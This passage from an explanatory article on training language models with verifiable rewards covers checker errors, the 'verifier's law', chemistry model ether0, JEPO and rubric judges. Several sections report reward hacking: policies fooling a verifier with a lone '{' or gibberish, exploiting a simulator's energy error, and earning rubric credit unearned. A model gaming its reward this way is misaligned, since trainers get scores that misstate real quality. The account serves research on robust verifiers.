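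| Formal proofs | Yes, once someone states them formally | Almost none in the kernel; a policy could exploit bad translations | Small per step, large per search | A model writes them; AlphaProof used millions | Yes, unless the verifier blocks gaps and new axioms |
| Self-judged answers | Yes | Frequent, and policies exploited them | One run of the judge | A model writes them, but the judge is weakest on hard ones | Its answer can manipulate the judge |

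Each rating in the table applies to a subject together with its verifier, so integrals rate well with a numerical check but belong in the bottom row if a language model marks them.

Engineers can repair some weaknesses by moving test files out of the policy's reach or spending more on slow checks. Missing answer keys are harder to repair because people usually have to write them. An exploitable false positive can ruin a training run even in a domain that does well on every other criterion.

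The hardest question to answer in advance is whether easier problems help. A designer can test this on a small scale by training a model only on the easier problems and then sampling many attempts at the hard ones. Prakash and Buvanesh ran such a trial, training only on medium-sized star-shaped graphs, and it succeeded. If the model still solves none of the hard problems, adding more easy problems of the same kind is unlikely to help.

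### The verifier's law

In July 2025 Jason Wei proposed a much simpler rule, which he calls the verifier's law. It holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He divides verifiability into five properties:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- A check takes a few seconds.
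- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The marks follow the quality of the solution closely.
- It is easy to rank different solutions to the same problem.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly calls verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI can learn, in a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2025). His conditions are that a model can restart a task, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward. These conditions explain why progress is slower in the physical world. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a second to propose but would take years to test.

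Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also points out that benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, and their history cannot show how much verifiability contributed to AI's success.

The star-shaped graphs show that how well a model learns a task is not strictly proportional to how verifiable the task is. Verifiability made the training possible, and the same program marked the large graphs throughout, but the model learned to solve them only when the training data included medium-sized ones.

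The ability to rank solutions explains some of these differences. Sun and colleagues' model could not learn to write Manufactoria programs until they gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. Wei suggests that averaging right-or-wrong marks over many examples can still give a benchmark a continuous score. That average helps compare two models, but it does not help GRPO, which needs marks that differ between attempts at the same problem.

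Wei illustrates the law with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions by repeated guessing and checking. One of its problems is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. The size of the outer hexagon gives every valid arrangement a score, so the system can improve an arrangement gradually without practising on easier problems. Most problems in an easy-to-hard curriculum have no such score, so gradual improvement has to come from practising on the easier problems.

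The law's broader prediction is hard to test because it covers only solvable tasks. If AI fails at an easily checked task, a defender can always reply that the task was impossible. Wei does set a rough deadline, predicting that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties.

### Variants and a gap are not enough

Simonds and Yoshiyama think LADDER's approach will probably work in any domain where a model can generate variants of a question and where checking an answer is easier than finding one. They suggest competitive programming, formal mathematics, planning and tasks for agents.

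Competitive programming meets both conditions, but Simonds and Yoshiyama propose to use the original problem's unit tests, which cannot mark a variant that changes the task. The claim should therefore require a verifier that can mark the variants as well as the original.

A domain should also qualify only if practice on the variants carries over to the original problems. The star-shaped graphs with only two branches met both of Simonds and Yoshiyama's conditions, and a program could mark them all, but practice on them did not help.

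For agents, even the effect of verifier errors on training is largely unknown. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the tests that mark agents' work, but no studies of this effect. Formal mathematics fits the claim best, since Lean can mark a proof of any variant of a problem.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Most mathematics and science questions come with a reference answer, and the verifier has to decide whether the policy's answer is equivalent. In one example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the task is to count the points where two diagonals cross inside a polygon with $n$ sides, if no three diagonals meet at one point. The reference answer is $\binom{n}{4}$, the number of ways to choose four corners. The model answered $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, which is the same number, but a rule-based checker marked it wrong. The checker also rejected 45° when the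 reference answer was $\pi/4$.

Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. GPT-4o supplied the correct marks, and it agreed closely with two human markers on a sample of 1,000 answers. The checkers' precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was at least 0.98 on every set of questions. Their recall, the share of right answers that they accept, was much lower in general science:

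| Checker | Recall, average of four mathematics sets | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|
| VERL, mostly text matching | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.93 | 0.47 |

If the Hugging Face checker's false negatives in science were random and it made no false positives, $J$ would be 0.47. Rad and colleagues' equation then predicts learning at about 67% of full speed on a problem the policy solves 10% of the time, and 29% on one it solves 90% of the time. The slowdown would be tolerable on the harder problems in a curriculum.

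But the errors are systematic. A checker that cannot match the polynomial to $\binom{n}{4}$ will reject it every time. If all of the policy's correct attempts take that form, the whole group scores 0 and the problem contributes nothing to training. The policy can learn to write the key's form only if it already does so occasionally. Huang and colleagues also found that recall fell for stronger models, because the questions that only those models can solve tend to have complicated answers. Hard problems are therefore the most likely to drop out of training this way.

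High precision also depends on the details of the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers mathematically identical to the reference answer. One of the checkers accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

One fix is to accept the answers that rules mark as correct and send only the rejected ones to a language model for a second check. When Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this hybrid, it averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer. A hybrid with a different verifier model raised the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 41.4% to 45.0%.

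The hybrid is easier to exploit than the rules alone. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier on correct judgements, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But the policy trained with this verifier learned to get answers accepted by writing a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, and its science score fell to 35.9%, below the untrained model's 36.4%.

Another verifier, xVerify, outputs its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. In a 550-step run with xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. The result comes from only one run, and a stronger policy might exploit weaknesses that this one did not.

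Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, extend the approach to answers such as matrices, sets, inequalities and piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and people sided with o3 in 94% of them. This does not measure either verifier's overall error rate, because it leaves out cases where both made the same mistake. They then trained four models on 248,000 generated problems, using a 120-billion-parameter language model as the verifier. The models gained 7 to 18 percentage points on a benchmark of these types of answer and also improved on questions with numerical or multiple-choice answers. The gains suggest that a good model can mark complicated answers accurately enough for training if it has a reference answer to compare them with.

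### Chemistry marked by software

Some chemistry problems are as easy to mark as integrals. One is to propose a molecule with two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both qualify, and a program can confirm either by counting atoms, without an answer key. The same program can mark the question for any other formula.

Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, used this task and 17 others to train ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model from the research organisation FutureHouse. The model writes its answers in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. The tasks show how quickly the quality of the marks can vary within one subject:

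| Task | How the verifier marks it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule with a given formula | Counts atoms | Some matching molecules are implausible |
| Identify a natural molecule from its formula and source organism | Accepts a similarity of at least 0.7 to the reference | Accepts near misses |
| Change a molecule's solubility | Uses a learned model to predict solubility | The policy may exploit the model's errors |
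| Choose starting materials for a reaction | Uses a learned model to predict the product | The reaction may not work in a laboratory |
| Predict smell, toxicity and similar properties | Compares a multiple-choice answer with experimental data | The policy can guess |

Narayanan and colleagues argue that science is well suited to this training because a chemist may be able to measure a molecule's solubility accurately, while designing a molecule with a chosen solubility is hard. However, the verifier used software to predict the solubility of each new molecule, since no laboratory could test every attempt in a training run. The reward was therefore based on predicted rather than measured solubility.

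The model that marked ether0's proposed reactions predicted the right product for 64.1% of the real reactions in Narayanan and colleagues' test. If ether0 proposed similar reactions, the marking model would reject roughly a third of the good ones. The number of bad reactions it would accept is unknown, and training could increase that number by steering ether0 toward the marking model's mistakes. By the end of training, ether0 could predict products with about 70% accuracy, which was better than the marking model.

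Narayanan and colleagues found that, on several open-ended tasks, some answers that passed the checks were molecules with undesirable parts. They removed these answers before one stage of training and later added a bonus for molecule quality to discourage new ones. A program can check for a bad feature once chemists have described it, but the policy may then produce molecules with a different one.

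For properties with no accurate predictor, the researchers used multiple-choice questions based on experiments. These can be marked reliably, but the answers are easier to guess. With four options, a policy that guesses at random is still rewarded a quarter of the time, and about 90% of groups of eight answers would contain both right and wrong ones. Options can also help a model work backwards. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed them from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, though some drop is normal because open questions are harder.

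ether0 did not depend on generated variants for its easy problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of the tasks, but Narayanan and colleagues still used its worked attempts to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Even so, up to 90% of groups received identical marks during training. The system therefore kept a store of problems that had recently produced mixed groups and returned to them until they stopped doing so. This saves computation, but it cannot supply a missing level of difficulty.

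### A simulator that gives away energy

Physical simulators can mark any new design without an answer key, and a task designer can make easier tasks by changing a distance or a weight. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training with less human involvement, lists errors in the environment among the main risks. A policy could exploit such errors in a simple simulator.

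Suppose the task is to design a machine that lets a weight bounce on a spring and then throws it as far as possible. The simulator uses Euler's method, which moves time forward in small steps and assumes that speed and force stay constant during each one. For a frictionless spring, this multiplies the energy at every step:

$$E_{\text{next}} = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E$$

Here $h$ is the length of a step and $\omega$ measures how fast the spring oscillates. The true energy is constant, but with $\omega = 10$ per second and steps of 0.01 seconds, the computed energy grows by 1% per step and reaches 2.7 times its original value after one second. Making the spring four times as stiff doubles $\omega$, and the computed energy then grows about fiftyfold in the same time.

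A policy rewarded for distance would therefore learn to choose the stiffest spring and let the weight bounce for as long as possible. It could learn this without any information about Euler's method, because the designs that exploit the method's error would score highest.

The verifier can catch this error by repeating the simulation with shorter steps, much as adaptive quadrature compares a coarse estimate with a finer one. With steps of 0.001 seconds, the first spring gains only about 11% in a second, so the two runs disagree and the error shows. The extra run takes ten times as many steps, though, and it cannot detect physics that the simulator leaves out. If the real machine has friction and the simulator does not, both runs will give the same wrong answer, and only a physical test will reveal the mistake.

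### The twin prime conjecture

Simonds and Yoshiyama also give an example variant tree for the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Their experiments cover only integrals, and nothing like LADDER's numerical check exists for the conjecture.

A program can easily check whether two numbers are twin primes above one million, as 1,000,037 and 1,000,039 are. Training a model to find such pairs would reward better searching, but the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many of them, needs a proof. Neither finding more pairs nor failing to find another would settle it.

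Lean could mark that proof and proofs of easier statements. The conjecture therefore passes the tests about new problems, verifier errors and generating variants. It is uncertain whether learning to solve the variants would help a model solve the original problem.

A curriculum for the twin prime conjecture could naturally use a smaller gap between primes at each level, but it might stall before reaching a gap of 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and other mathematicians soon reduced the bound to 246. An obstacle known as the parity problem stops the methods behind these results from reaching 2 on their own. A policy could master every level above that obstacle and still lack the idea needed to pass it. LADDER's two unsolved MIT integrals were a small example of the same difficulty.

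### Rewarding answers that a program can only partly check

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, propose a method for problems that have a reference answer but no simple way to compare it with the policy's. Their method, JEPO, asks how probable the policy's reasoning makes the reference answer. If $x$ is the question, $c_i$ the reasoning in attempt $i$ and $a^*$ the reference answer, the simplest version gives the reasoning an advantage of

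$$\log \pi(a^* \mid x, c_i) - v_i$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy assigns and $v_i$ is the average of the same logarithm over the other attempts. A second part of the update trains the policy to write the reference answer after its own reasoning.

One example asks for the value of $c$ that gives the circle $x^2 - 10x + y^2 + 6y + c = 0$ a radius of 1. Completing the square gives $34 - c = 1$, so the answer is 33. Suppose the model gives "33" a probability of 90% after an attempt that reaches this equation, but only 2% after an attempt that makes a sign error. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.1 and −3.9, so the first attempt gets the higher advantage. The method can therefore learn from differences between attempts even when none of them ends with the right answer.

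JEPO did as well as RLVR on mathematics problems with short answers. It did better on a mixed collection when answers were compared leniently, partly because RLVR could use only some of the problems. For written proofs, JEPO beat ordinary training on the reference proofs, but Tang and colleagues measured success by the probability the model assigned to those proofs. That measure is close to what JEPO trains for, and it does not show that the model's own proofs are correct.

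Long answers also make probability a poor measure of correctness. In a reference proof of 1,000 tokens, reducing the average probability per token from 90% to 89% lowers the natural logarithm of the whole proof's probability by about 11, while reducing the probability of one decisive step from 50% to 1% lowers it by only 3.9. The reward may depend more on wording than on the key step, and it can penalise a correct proof that uses a different method.

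The approach is more promising for shorter answers. Gupta and Joshi report a related method that uses the average probability of the reference answer's tokens as the reward. On general questions, it scored a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker. However, such rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. These methods also need a reference answer for every problem, so they cannot mark the variants that LADDER's model writes for itself.

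Aggarwal and colleagues train a language model to compare several attempts at a problem, starting with problems that have verifiable answers. They then use its comparisons as rewards, including for instructions that have no reference answer, and report better results than with either rule-based checkers or ordinary reward models. This widens the range of possible tasks, but the attempts are judged only against each other, so the most convincing one can be rewarded even if all of them are wrong.

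Another option is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. The criteria for a medical answer might include recommending urgent treatment and mentioning a dangerous drug interaction. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge wrongly marked 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of scientific ones as met. As training continued, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the answers had not met rose from 39% to 65%.

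A stronger judge showed no such rise. But when other judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had improved on the listed criteria while its answers became worse in ways the list did not cover. Better rubrics help. In another study, policies scored 35.9 on a health benchmark when the rubric writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they did not. But using reference answers again requires someone to answer each question before the policy can train on it.
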